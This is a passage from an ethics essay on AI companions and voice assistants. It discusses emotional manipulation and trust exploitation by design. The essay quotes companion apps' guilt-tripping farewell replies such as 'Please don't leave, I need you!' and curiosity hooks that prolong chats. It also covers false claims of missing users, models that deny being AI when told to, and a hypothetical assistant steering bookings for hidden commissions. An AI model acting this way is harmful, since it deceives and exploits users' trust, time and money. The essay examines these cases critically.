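An auditor of voice products would have to score recordings. De Freitas and colleagues' coders read typed replies and would have passed "Okay, bye" as harmless, but it can sound wounded when said slowly with a falling pitch. The auditor would also have to check whether the assistant starts talking again just as the user is about to hang up.

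### Designed or learned

The audit doesn't show why the apps produced these replies. An employee may have written a system prompt telling the model to keep users talking, or a company may have selected the model for long conversations. The model may also have learned the behavior from human writing, which is full of people who don't want others to leave. The arm-grabbing reply puts its action between asterisks, as people do in online role-play, so that reply, at least, probably came from role-play or fiction. De Freitas and colleagues leave the question to future research.

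Flourish's clean record proves that a companion app can let users leave, though the other companies may not have intended to stop them. Joshi and colleagues argue that differences between platforms point to design choices even when no one chose a particular reply. As a point about responsibility, this is persuasive. Whatever produced the replies in 2025, the five companies have since had a published list of them, so a company that leaves them in place now is choosing to do so.

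### Whether a friend does the same

People seldom end a conversation in one step. The sociologists Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks described in 1973 how one speaker says something like "well, okay", which gives the other a chance to bring up anything left to discuss. "Before you go" and "You're leaving already?" are both ordinary things to say at that point, and many guests would take the second as a compliment. The audit counted "You're leaving already?" as manipulation, and it was the most common tactic. Even if every reply that used it were excluded, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps would still count as manipulative.

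A friend who says "already?" when a guest gets up to leave is usually sorry that the evening is over, and gives up her own time if it continues. She can see when her guest is tired, and she doesn't say it very often. De Freitas, speaking to Karpas, contrasts a good friend, whom people go back to repeatedly, with a needy one who demands their constant presence. Someone who protested at more than half of all goodbyes, as the companions on PolyBuzz and Talkie did, would soon seem needy. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai also carried advertising at the time of the audit, so their makers could earn money from the extra minutes. The comparison with friends justifies only the mild messages, because most people would worry about a friend whose partner said "I exist solely for you" whenever she got ready to go out.

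### One guilt message and one curiosity message

The message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulative on the pressure account because it makes leaving feel unkind. On the hidden-influence account it mostly isn't, because the appeal is obvious, though the company's reason for keeping it may be hidden. It doesn't bypass reason either, since the user can think about it for as long as she likes. On Noggle's trickery account, it is manipulative if someone at the company wanted users to feel guilt that didn't fit the facts, but there may be no trickster if the model picked up the line from novels and nobody noticed.

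The accounts lead to almost the opposite conclusions about "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." This message applies very little pressure, and its influence is much less obvious. According to the HBS AI Institute's announcement, it has less effect on people's curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. This supports the view that hiddenness matters, at least for this kind of message. Klenk's carelessness account applies to both messages if the company kept them only because they prolonged conversations.

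A regulator who followed the pressure account would therefore ban the plea and allow the curiosity message, which kept people more than twice as long. The trickery account gives a more useful test for the curiosity message, namely whether the assistant had anything to tell. Jessie sent the same line to everyone in that group, whatever they had been talking about. An assistant with real news for a departing user could put it in the farewell: "Bye, and take the bus, because the 9:40 is cancelled."

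## Whether simulated feeling deceives people who know it is a machine

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded phone calls to an audience of software developers. The caller was Duplex, a Google program that makes appointments by phone for its user. It booked a haircut in one call and asked a restaurant for a table in the other, and the people who answered apparently took it for a human. The audience cheered. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying" because Google had not said that the caller was a machine and had added "ummm" and "aaah" to deceive the person at the other end. Meyer (2018) reports in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* that within the week Google promised a version "with disclosure built-in".

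In Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human*, the speech researcher Timo Baumann explains that an "um" can help listeners by signalling that important information is coming, though he suspected that Duplex merely put its fillers in plausible places. Even without them, the receptionist would probably have mistaken Duplex for a person. If Duplex had opened with "I'm an automated booking service", the same "um" would have helped her catch the time of the appointment without fooling her.

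People who are unsure whether they are talking to a machine can ask, but they may not get a true answer. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026) tested whether text and voice models admit to being AI when a user asks directly, using 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Under ordinary instructions the models often admitted it. They admitted it much less often when playing a character, such as "a female called Jane", and hardly ever when their instructions forbade it. The paper would let a system answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which it treats as a question about a role, but never to "Are you a human?"

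Most users of voice assistants know they are talking to a machine. Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, knew this when he asked Juniper, one of ChatGPT's voices, whether they were friends. "Of course we are!" it replied, he recounts in *The Precautionary Approach to AI*, on the Blog of the APA. Two years earlier, ChatGPT had told him that it could not form friendships. Juniper did not fool Selinger, but another user might also know that it is a machine and still feel cared for. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has deceived that user, and about what.

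### Kinds of deception

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher says that a machine deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and doing so serves some further end, its own or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about. External state deception concerns the world, as when an assistant says that a hotel has one room left when it has twenty. In superficial state deception, a machine seems to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has. Margot Kaminski and colleagues gave the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

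*Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, uses the term "dishonest anthropomorphism" for both a robot's hidden camera and its false show of feeling. John Danaher objects to grouping them because he thinks the hidden camera is a serious wrong and the show of feeling usually isn't deception.

Knowing that an assistant is a machine doesn't protect users from hidden state deception. Suppose a user tells June, her AI companion, about her divorce, and the company secretly uses what she said to choose advertisements. Danaher would call this betrayal. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's idea of a "thick" relation, such as friendship or family, in which a shared history creates duties of loyalty, and he argues that a machine sold as a companion can fall under those duties. He also thinks that people who regard all relationships with AI companions as fake can't easily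 explain why the betrayal is worse than ordinary data collection. That seems wrong, because a con man's friendship is fake from the start, yet his victims have a worse complaint than people whose pockets he picked.

In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media scholar Simone Natale describes a milder kind of deception, which he calls banal deception. It is an everyday illusion that users partly see through but help to sustain because it is useful to them. Someone who says "Thanks, June" and lets herself imagine a person may find the conversation easier that way. In later work cited by Babel and colleagues, Steven Umbrello and Natale place deception on a continuum from banal to strong. The Duplex calls belong near the strong end. June's affection is harder to place, because a user who starts by playing along might take it more seriously after a year.

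### The argument and a robot dog

The case against simulated feeling has four steps:

1. An assistant that says "I missed you", or sighs tenderly, asserts or implies that it has a feeling.
2. It has no such feeling, or at least nobody has good reason to think that it has.
3. Users rely on the implied feeling when they trust the assistant, confide in it or grow fond of it.
4. It is wrong to lead people to rely on something false or groundless.

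If all four are true, building such an assistant is wrong even when every user knows that it is a machine.

In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) made an early version of this argument about AIBO, a robot dog that expressed six "emotions" by wagging its tail, moving its body or changing the colour of its eyes. Sony advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow replied that a robot dog has no experiences and so can't share anyone else's. He argued that its owner can get most of the benefits of a real pet only by mistaking the robot for one, consciously or not. In his view, people have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, so a maker acts wrongly if it intends or foresees that customers will delude themselves in this way.

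### Whether a sigh claims anything

An assistant that says "I missed you" is claiming a feeling, but it can also seem fond of its user without words. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in *Nature* in 2023 that chatbots shouldn't use emojis. People respond instinctively to anything that looks like a face, even a cartoon, so a row of laughing faces can give someone the pleasure of having amused a friend when there is no friend. A tender sigh from a voice assistant may have a similar effect, and it is harder to ignore than an emoji.

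Yet people often use the language of feeling without claiming to feel anything. Someone who says "I'm afraid the 9:40 isn't running" is not reporting fear, and nobody takes a recorded apology at a railway station as a sign of real regret. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, go further and hold that emotional signals help two parties coordinate, and that the truth of a signal depends on how well it does this, not on any inner state behind it. On this view, a bright "Got it!" would be honest if the assistant had set the right timer. This is persuasive for set phrases and most tones of voice, but much less so for "I missed you last night", which refers to a particular person and night and does little except keep the user talking.

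### Whether the machine feels anything

Sparrow could assume that AIBO felt nothing, and he conceded that his argument would no longer hold if engineers gave a robot a real personality. The same assumption is harder to make about language models. Babel and colleagues, for example, call a machine's claim to selfhood "an explicit lie" and write that no machine can have emotions at present. Both claims are hard to reconcile with their footnote, which says they remain agnostic about whether AI is sentient. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, suggests that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities may turn out to have no basis.

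Danaher's objection starts from the problem of other minds. Nobody can inspect another person's feelings, so a woman has to judge her partner's love by how he behaves. Danaher applies the same standard to machines and calls this ethical behaviourism. If a robot consistently behaves as if it cares for someone, that person is justified in treating the care as genuine. He claims that behaviour is the best evidence of feelings anyone has, not that feelings are nothing but behaviour. He thinks evidence about brains shouldn't override it. Some people with hydrocephalus lack much of the usual brain tissue but act like everybody else, and their friends don't doubt their feelings.

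But this evidence is less trustworthy when it comes from a language model, which learned "I missed you" from people who did miss someone and could produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. The developer can also make June indifferent by changing a line in the system prompt. Danaher can answer that behaviour counts only if it is consistent and complete, and that affection which disappears after an edit is neither.

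But this answer also counts against many products now on sale. June claims to have missed the user, yet it did nothing about her absence, and it keeps her talking past midnight when she has to be up at six. Danaher himself writes that a robot which signals affection but acts against its user's interests may be a "false friend". His theory allows for honest affection from a machine, but June's would fail his test. (Whether a machine that passed it could be a friend is a question for a later section.)

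An assistant that says "I'm only a program and I feel nothing" can also mislead people, because it presents an open question as settled. A developer can train a model to say this as easily as the opposite, so neither statement is good evidence of what the machine feels, if anything. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats the question as uncertain.

Still, general uncertainty about whether machines can feel does little to support a chatbot's claim that it missed a user last night. An ordinary chatbot computes nothing about a user between her conversations, so even if it has feelings of some kind while it is replying, it could not have missed her then. The argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody has good reason to think the feeling exists.

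Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell count reckless disregard for the truth as deception if it serves an ulterior purpose, and Danaher extends their account of deceptive speech to tone and appearance. A company that writes "I missed you" into a script because it lengthens conversations is being deceptive by Isaac and Bridewell's standard. An assistant could avoid both this false claim and an overconfident denial that it has feelings by saying, "Nobody knows for certain whether programs like me feel anything, but I wasn't running last night, so I can't have missed you."

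### What a user who knows believes

A person can know that a voice assistant is a machine and still believe that it cares about her. If it doesn't, she is wrong about its feelings. Other people don't believe that the assistant cares but react as though it did.

Many early AIBO owners seem to have reacted in this way. Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman studied owners who shared their feelings in an online chatroom, and fewer than 10 per cent of them suggested that their robot had rights or could be blamed for anything, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* This evidence is weaker than it looks, because somebody can believe that a robot dog is sad without believing that it has rights. But one owner interviewed by the newspaper did describe a divided reaction. She knew that Lila, her old robot dog, had no feelings, but she still felt guilty when she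 played with the newer ones.

In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant who could tell that the chatbot was a bot said that it "still felt like it was trying to be understanding". Another found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* applies to chatbots a theory from research on human relationships, which holds that people feel close to someone whose replies make them feel understood, validated and cared for. This may explain the warmer reaction, since a chatbot can give such replies even if the user knows it is a machine.

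Sparrow insists that people who love a robot as they would love a dog must subconsciously hold a false belief, but their love may instead be an automatic reaction that persists despite what they know. A tourist on a glass walkway over a canyon may tremble while knowing that the floor will hold. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this sort of reaction "alief", to distinguish it from belief. If a user's fondness for June is like the tourist's fear, June hasn't deceived her. Her complaint would then be that the company exploits reactions her knowledge doesn't control, which is closer to manipulation than to deception.

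Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* cites legal scholar Jeannie Marie Paterson's view that users may never quite give up the idea that a companion is "authentic or real", even if they say they know it is a machine. A proposal by Christian Tarsney, which Babel and colleagues mention, could help identify such users. He proposes that an AI system deceives people when it leads them away from beliefs that they would otherwise endorse. A researcher could explain to users how the company came to choose "I missed you" and then ask whether they still thought that June cared. Those who changed their minds had been relying on the claim, even if they had earlier said they weren't.

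### Whether the illusion wrongs anyone

Sparrow uses a version of the experience machine thought experiment to argue that illusions are bad for people. A family connects its grandparents to a virtual reality device. The grandparents believe they are at dances and on ski slopes, but they are lying in a drab room with hardly any visitors. Sparrow thinks few people would find this acceptable even if the grandparents agreed to it, and he concludes that illusory experiences add no value to a life.

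The family in the example has also stopped visiting, so a reader may object to the neglect and not to the illusion. Sparrow makes the objection about neglect separately in *In The Hands Of Machines* (2006), where he and Linda Sparrow call it unethical to replace genuine social contact with robots. That objection would not apply to somebody who talks to June for ten minutes after an evening with friends.

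Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, use a different standard. They hold that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, because what matters is the false belief it creates. The deception is wrong, in their view, when it harms individuals or society. The ten-minute user would then have no complaint, but somebody who loses sleep because she thinks June will be lonely would. Sparrow would say that the maker has wronged both of them if both are deluded. But Sparrow himself describes the duty to see the world accurately as too weak to count for much against a harmless pleasure. It counts for more when a company profits from the mistake and could easily correct it.

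Isaac and Bridewell, by contrast, want robots to be able to tell white lies. If a friend shows someone a bad poem, "You must have put a lot of work into it" is evasive and kind, and they think a sociable robot needs the same skill. For them, whether a deception is acceptable depends on its purpose. Danaher calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the play in which Cyrano writes love letters for a handsomer man to pass off as his own. An assistant that says "I'm sorry that hurts" to calm a child during an injection is speaking for a nurse who wants the child to be all right, while June's "I missed you" may come from a company that wants another twenty minutes of the user's time.

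### The comparison with fiction

People cry at films without believing that anyone has died. The philosopher Colin Radford asked in 1975 how readers can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina when they know she never existed. Philosophers still disagree, but few accuse Tolstoy of deceiving his readers. Raffaele Rodogno draws on this debate in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* to reject the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares speaking machines to stage magic, where the audience knows it is watching an illusion.

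Selinger argues that humanlike AI differs from fiction in three ways. First, fiction has clear boundaries. People who choose a horror film know that the monster can't attack them, whereas chatbot users can't see how a company's motives shape what the chatbot says. Second, books and films usually have fixed content, while a chatbot can adapt to its user. Third, books and films end, but a chatbot is always ready to continue. Selinger concludes that people can meaningfully consent to ordinary fiction but find it much harder to consent to a humanlike chatbot, and he therefore argues for a cautious approach to design.

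Role-playing games are a problem for this reply because they show that fixed content and an ending are common in fiction but not essential to it. In Dungeons & Dragons, a game master adapts the story to the players without a fixed script, and one story can run for years. Players grow attached to characters and may grieve when one dies, but nobody has deceived them. Selinger argues that video game characters have far fewer points of personal reference than a chatbot does. That is true of most video games, but a game master who has known the players since school can refer to almost anything in their lives.

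Selinger's point about boundaries is stronger. Players know when they are playing, and if one of them asks, "Wait, are you actually upset with me?", the game master will drop the character and answer. Gausen and colleagues' rule about sincere questions would give chatbot users a similar way to get an honest answer, but only about whether the system is an AI, not about whether it really missed them.

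A game also needs players who have agreed to play. Lines such as "I missed you" are part of the game for someone who set up a romance with June, but not for someone who only wanted a weather forecast. And when June, in character, asks the user to stay for another hour or buy a subscription, the exchange is no longer only fiction, because the user would be spending real time or money.

### What disclosure achieves

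Several laws (described in a later section) require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. Such a notice can greatly affect people who would otherwise mistake the machine for a human. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from a human or a voice chatbot. Purchases fell by about 80 per cent when the chatbot identified itself at the start. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of an AI sales agent, still treats this effect of early disclosure as known.

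In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had students in Germany exchange written answers to personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. Either other students or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI wrote less and felt less close to their partner, but they still developed some closeness. Among those who thought their partner was human, the model's answers created more closeness than the students' answers did, apparently because the model disclosed more about its invented characters.

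Experiments on sympathetic replies support the same conclusion. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt less heard if they believed that an AI had replied. But with accurate labels, they felt equally heard by the AI and by humans, because the AI's replies were better. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports that a later study also found that people responded less favorably to replies when they were labeled as AI. As its title indicates, people may still prefer a human reply when they have the choice.

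In all these experiments, some people believed they were dealing with a human, whereas users of an AI companion generally know they aren't. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." It had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured, including how understood and cared for people felt. A blunter banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw it trusted the chatbot slightly less, but they felt just as cared for, were about as sure they had been in the right, and were no more willing to make amends.

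Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a notice that worked better. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured how much their support for it changed on a 100-point scale.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
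| The same label, plus the chatbot's instructions and aim | 6.3 points |

At least 98 per cent of people in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the plain label. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to conceal its goal. People who read it rated the chatbot about five points colder than those who saw only the label did.

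For June, a comparable notice might read, "June says it missed you because users who heard this talked for longer." Neither experiment tested anything like that, and political persuasion by an unfamiliar chatbot is very different from a year of affection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect might also wear off. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their blunter banner also described the chatbot's behaviour and changed opinions of it without changing its influence. Specific instructions may be harder to dismiss than a general warning. Both experiments used typed chat, where a banner can stay on the screen. A voice assistant would have to speak its notice, and users could forget it or get tired of hearing it.

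Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may even harm them. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge or tease them, according to UWM's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. A reminder could encourage them to share more, and sharing intimate details tends to strengthen attachment, as MSUToday (2026) explains. Other users already feel sad that their companion is artificial, and a reminder at a bad moment could deepen their distress. The two researchers warn that in extreme cases a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

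Their argument draws on related research rather than a trial of reminders. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that reminders may be ineffective, but it tested one short conversation, so it can't show how repeated reminders affect someone who depends on a companion. A company could avoid some of the risk by explaining during setup how it chose the character's expressions of feeling, and by answering truthfully whenever the user asks.

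## Whether warm design exploits human trust

A company could tell the truth about its product and still take advantage of its customers. Suppose the maker of a voice assistant called June explains during setup that June is a program and that it says "I missed you" because the phrase lengthens conversations. A user who has read this may still take June's advice more readily than a website's, because June sounds fond of her. If the company then makes money from her trust, she can complain that it exploited her, even though it didn't lie to her.

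The strongest argument against humanlike voices develops this complaint:

1. People can't help treating a humanlike voice as a person, which includes trusting it.
2. The habit of trusting evolved among human beings, who can deceive one another only within limits.
3. A commercial assistant lacks those limits and serves its owner.
4. Profiting from trust that its object doesn't deserve is exploitation.

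The conclusion is that machines should sound like machines. The writer Stewart Brand said much the same in the week of the Duplex demonstration. He wrote that the "synthetic voice of synthetic intelligence should sound synthetic" because successful spoofing of any kind destroys trust (reposted in Willison, 2018).

### Exploitation with consent and without lies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them by using their vulnerability for one's own benefit. A chess player who attacks an opponent's weak defence also uses a vulnerability, but few people would call that unfair.

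In 1661 John Locke described a merchant who charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that usually sells for £100. The merchant does not lie or use force. The captain knows what he is buying, agrees to the price and is better off than he would be without an anchor. Locke still thought the sale unjust, because the merchant based the price on one man's desperation instead of the going rate. He saw nothing wrong with charging more for corn in a town close to famine, as long as that was the market price there and people could afford it.

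Locke's standard allows a companion app to charge everybody $20 a month, even if lonely people value it most. The app would violate that standard if it learned from a user's late-night conversations that she has nobody else and then asked her for $60.

Such deals are puzzling because the company had no duty to offer June to anyone, so it seems odd to blame it for an offer that the user prefers to nothing. In *Exploitation*, Wertheimer asks whether a deal can be seriously wrong when both sides agree to it and gain from it. His answer, roughly, is that it can be unfair if the price is far from what a competitive market would produce. He rightly separates this from the question of whether the state should forbid such deals, since the ship might sink if the anchor sale were banned.

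People who trust someone often give up vigilance rather than money. Someone who takes a friend's advice about a hotel can sensibly skip comparing ten others, because the friend wants her to have a good trip. If she relaxes in the same way with an assistant that has no such concern for her, she lowers her guard and gets nothing in return. One way to judge whether a company has exploited her trust is to ask whether she would have got better terms by staying vigilant.

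### How well the premises hold up

The evidence that social responses are automatic is mixed, as an earlier section described, but how strongly people respond may depend on how many humanlike cues a product has. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) proposes that a name, an avatar and a personality each strengthen the automatic response, and that even fully informed users grant social standing to a system that can't return it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, argues that the tendency may be hard to overcome because it evolved. If so, explaining it to users won't necessarily let them control it.

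Being polite to a machine is far from trusting it, but there is more direct evidence on trust. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind review of the risks of humanlike AI, cites a 2019 experiment in which people felt more emotional trust in an assistant with a realistic voice than in one that sounded synthetic. The review does not object to trust that matches what a system can do, but considers it less appropriate for developers to encourage trust based on feelings of closeness. This argument holds even if only some people respond this way, as long as there are enough of them to make the voice profitable.

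The premise about evolution relies on deception being hard work. Most people feel guilty, forget their own stories or get tired of pretending, so somebody who has been kind for a year is probably kind. The same inference would fail for software, which can easily keep up a manner indefinitely. But people were never very good at spotting liars. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found in a 2006 review of experiments that people told lies from truths only about 54 per cent of the time. The consequences liars face afterwards probably protect people more than their own instincts do.

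In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) makes a similar argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which is reliance on a friend's character, from social trust, which is reliance on strangers to behave predictably. The first rests on morals and reputation, the second mainly on laws and security measures. Schneier can trust an Uber driver he doesn't know because the company tracks them both and they rate each other. He argues that corporations profit when customers mistake a service for a friend, and that people will make this mistake more often with AI because they talk to it. On this account, a warm voice leads people to trust a product as they would a friend, when it deserves only as much trust as laws and contracts can secure.

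Schneier calls internet services "double agents" because they seem to work for the user while secretly working for their owners. Human employees also answer to a business, but a hotel receptionist may quietly tell a guest that the place next door is cheaper, while an assistant will do so only if its developer allows it. Some developers set limits, such as Anthropic, whose constitution lets businesses restrict what Claude does for their customers but not turn Claude against them. So owners have an incentive to make assistants serve them over users, but not every product works that way. Listeners can't tell from an assistant's voice whose interests it serves.

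The premise about profit is too broad. If a satnav's kind voice wins a nervous driver's trust, but the route is good and the price is ordinary, the company has profited from her trust without treating her unfairly. The premise becomes plausible if it covers only cases in which a company profits by giving customers worse terms because trust has made them less careful. On this narrower premise, a company can use a warm voice to exploit people, but need not.

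### The voice called Sky

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice called Sky. Parmy Olson wrote in a Taipei Times column that the voice giggled at a silly hat and suddenly complimented a man's outfit while helping him with algebra. Olson suspected a commercial motive, because ChatGPT's growth had stalled and a flirtatious manner might keep people coming back. Many listeners thought they heard Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI that a man falls in love with in the film *Her*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted the word "her". Grantham-Philips (2024) reported that Johansson called the voice "eerily similar" to her own and that OpenAI said it would stop using it.

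Altman had asked Johansson the previous September to become a voice of ChatGPT. According to her statement, he said her voice would be "comforting to people" and help consumers feel at ease with AI. She declined, and he asked again a few days before the demonstration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, concluded that OpenAI had probably lied when it called the resemblance a coincidence. He compared the case to Bette Midler's, who refused to sing in a Ford commercial and successfully appealed after the company hired an impersonator.

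The Washington Post later found that OpenAI had hired Sky's actress in June 2023, months before Altman approached Johansson (relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Didn't Copy Scarlett Johansson's Voice for ChatGPT, Records Show*). So the company can't have hired the actress because Johansson refused, but it could still have liked her voice because it resembled Johansson's in the film.

Johansson complained that a company had used her identity without permission. Her consent and a fee would have settled that, but they would not settle a listener's complaint about misplaced trust. The best evidence for the listener's complaint is in OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). OpenAI chose five actors from more than 400 applicants, using criteria that included "an approachable voice that inspires trust" and a voice that was "warm, engaging, confidence-inspiring, charismatic". An actor's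 charm is no evidence that the model gets its facts right, and the voice would inspire just as much trust if the model made more mistakes.

OpenAI therefore selected for trust that wasn't based on accuracy. It is much harder to show that the company took unfair advantage of anyone. Users got a voice that many of them liked, could choose from four others, and paid no more for Sky. The case shows how a company can acquire the means to exploit people's trust, but nothing in it suggests that users who trusted Sky got worse terms.

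### Paid warmth between people

Many people are paid to be warm. In *The Managed Heart* (1983), the sociologist Arlie Hochschild described how Delta Air Lines taught flight attendants to think of the cabin as their home and the passengers as their guests. Passengers know that the airline pays for the smiles, and few feel exploited. Hochschild worried more about the workers, who risked losing touch with their own feelings. A nurse's warmth is even easier to defend, because she has training and professional duties, probably cares to some extent, and earns nothing extra if the patient stays another night.

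People do object to paid warmth when the pay depends on the customer's affection. Hosts in Japanese nightclubs earn commission on the drinks their customers buy, and some customers fall in love and run up ruinous debts. Since June 2025, Japanese law has barred hosts from using a customer's romantic feelings to get her to order, for instance by hinting that the relationship will end if she doesn't. The law applies even though she knows she is in a nightclub, just as June's user knows that June is a program. If June said, "I can't go on seeing you unless you upgrade," it would be using the same method.

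Regulated professions let practitioners profit from warm service by limiting what they may gain, without requiring them to sound colder. A therapist charges for sympathetic attention, but the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids her to ask current clients for testimonials, or to have sex with clients during therapy or for at least two years afterwards. Wertheimer uses a doctor who sleeps with his patients as one of his test cases for exploitation. American law also prohibits doctors from taking payment for referrals under federal health programmes.

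An alternative to a robotic voice is to hold an assistant's maker to a duty of loyalty like a doctor's or lawyer's. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed such duties in 2016 for companies that hold people's data, which he called information fiduciaries. Under a strict version of this duty, June could keep its voice, but its maker couldn't take money for steering the user. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company that depends on advertising can hardly be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. This objection is serious, but it counts more against the business model than against the duty.

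### Letting users choose

Mowshowitz thought Altman's original idea was good. He would let users choose an assistant that sounds like a particular real person, provided that the person consents, takes part and gets paid. He would like to be able to buy or rent Johansson's voice if she offered it. These conditions deal with the performer's complaint. To answer the exploitation argument as well, a defender would have to add that people who choose a voice also accept its effect on their judgement.

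Users may not know how a device's personality affects them. The World Economic Forum's *Should our digital tools have more ‘personality’?* proposes a slider that would let each user set a device anywhere from "utilitarian tool to best friend". The article also points out that a strong personality can benefit a company by increasing retention and by making people more forgiving of bugs, since they think of the device as alive. A user who chooses "best friend" has presumably not agreed to tolerate more bugs.

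But customers have some power over designers. The article also reports that Google and Amazon made their assistants say less after simple commands, to avoid annoying people who only wanted the lights off.

People might also adapt to warm machines and discount the warmth, as they do with a salesman's. The failure to replicate the Stanford politeness result on desktop computers is some reason to expect this. But companies can keep adjusting a voice as people get used to it, whereas the manner of desktop computers stayed the same. Adaptation also has a drawback. If people learn to distrust friendly voices on the phone, they will be less likely to believe a nurse who calls with test results.

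### Four people who might consent

After the GPT-4o announcement, a BGR columnist wrote that he would never forget that ChatGPT was an AI without feelings, however human it sounded. He wanted a voice with some personality but planned to turn the emotion down. His consent is good enough because he knows what the voice is, has a use for it and can change it, though it would not cover a commission nobody had told him about.

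A lonely adult is just as entitled to decide for herself, and it would be insulting to treat her as incapable. But a warm voice may affect her more. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had been made more aware of their loneliness saw a robot as more humanlike. They also cite users who felt close to their voice assistant and were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one, which gives a company room to raise the price. Her position is a little like that of Locke's captain, in that her consent is valid but someone needs to examine the terms. A fair company would charge her what it charges everyone else, keep sales offers out of conversations in which she is upset, and let her take June's stored memories to a competitor.

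Children can't give this kind of consent, so their parents do it for them. A parent who approves a homework helper may have no idea how it talks at bedtime. Akbulut and colleagues cite evidence that young children carry what they learn from humanlike technology into their ideas about people. Warmth alone is not the problem, since good children's television presenters are warm. American regulators, however, have since 1974 barred the hosts of children's programmes from advertising products during their own shows, because young viewers trust them. An assistant that is a child's friend and also recommends toys would combine the roles that this rule separates. (A later section covers the child protection laws that apply to chatbots.)

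Dementia makes consent unstable, because a woman may understand in the morning that a voice assistant is a program and take it for her daughter by evening. Correcting her could distress her each time, and her consent in the morning doesn't obviously cover talking to the assistant when she thinks it is her daughter. Her family will probably decide for her, but they may have an interest of their own if the assistant leads to fewer phone calls. Since nobody can rely on her consent, the assistant has to be good for her by some measure other than how long she talks to it, and letting it sell her anything would be very hard to justify.

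### Assistants that advertise and buy

Suppose a user asks June for a hotel. The one that suits her best costs £120, but another costs £140 and pays June's maker a 15 per cent commission. June says, "I found a lovely place, and I think you'll adore it," and books the £140 hotel. The user pays £20 more, and the company gains £21, because she didn't check. This meets the narrower definition of exploitation, even if June never says anything false about the hotel.

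Schneier asks whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because the hotel is the best deal or because its owner paid a kickback. He expects such motives to be easier to hide in conversation. Speech also makes hotels harder to compare. A screen can show ten with their prices, but few people would listen to a list that long. An agent such as Muse or Dots can also complete the purchase, so its user may never learn what else was available.

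Schneier was predicting what companies would do based on their incentives, and OpenAI has promised that advertisements won't affect ChatGPT's answers. There is some evidence, though, that humanlike design affects spending. Paolo Riva and colleagues reported in 2015 that people gambled more on a slot machine when the researchers had described it in human terms. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (Olof-Ors and Smit, 2025) cites research in which talking to an online shop's chatbot increased customers' trust, satisfaction and loyalty, along with their intention to buy.

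By law, a person who buys on someone else's behalf generally may not keep a commission that the seller paid them in secret. An auditor could test whether an assistant follows an equivalent rule by sending it the same requests with sellers' commissions switched on and off. If its recommendations change, the company is exploiting its customers' trust.

### Confidences as data

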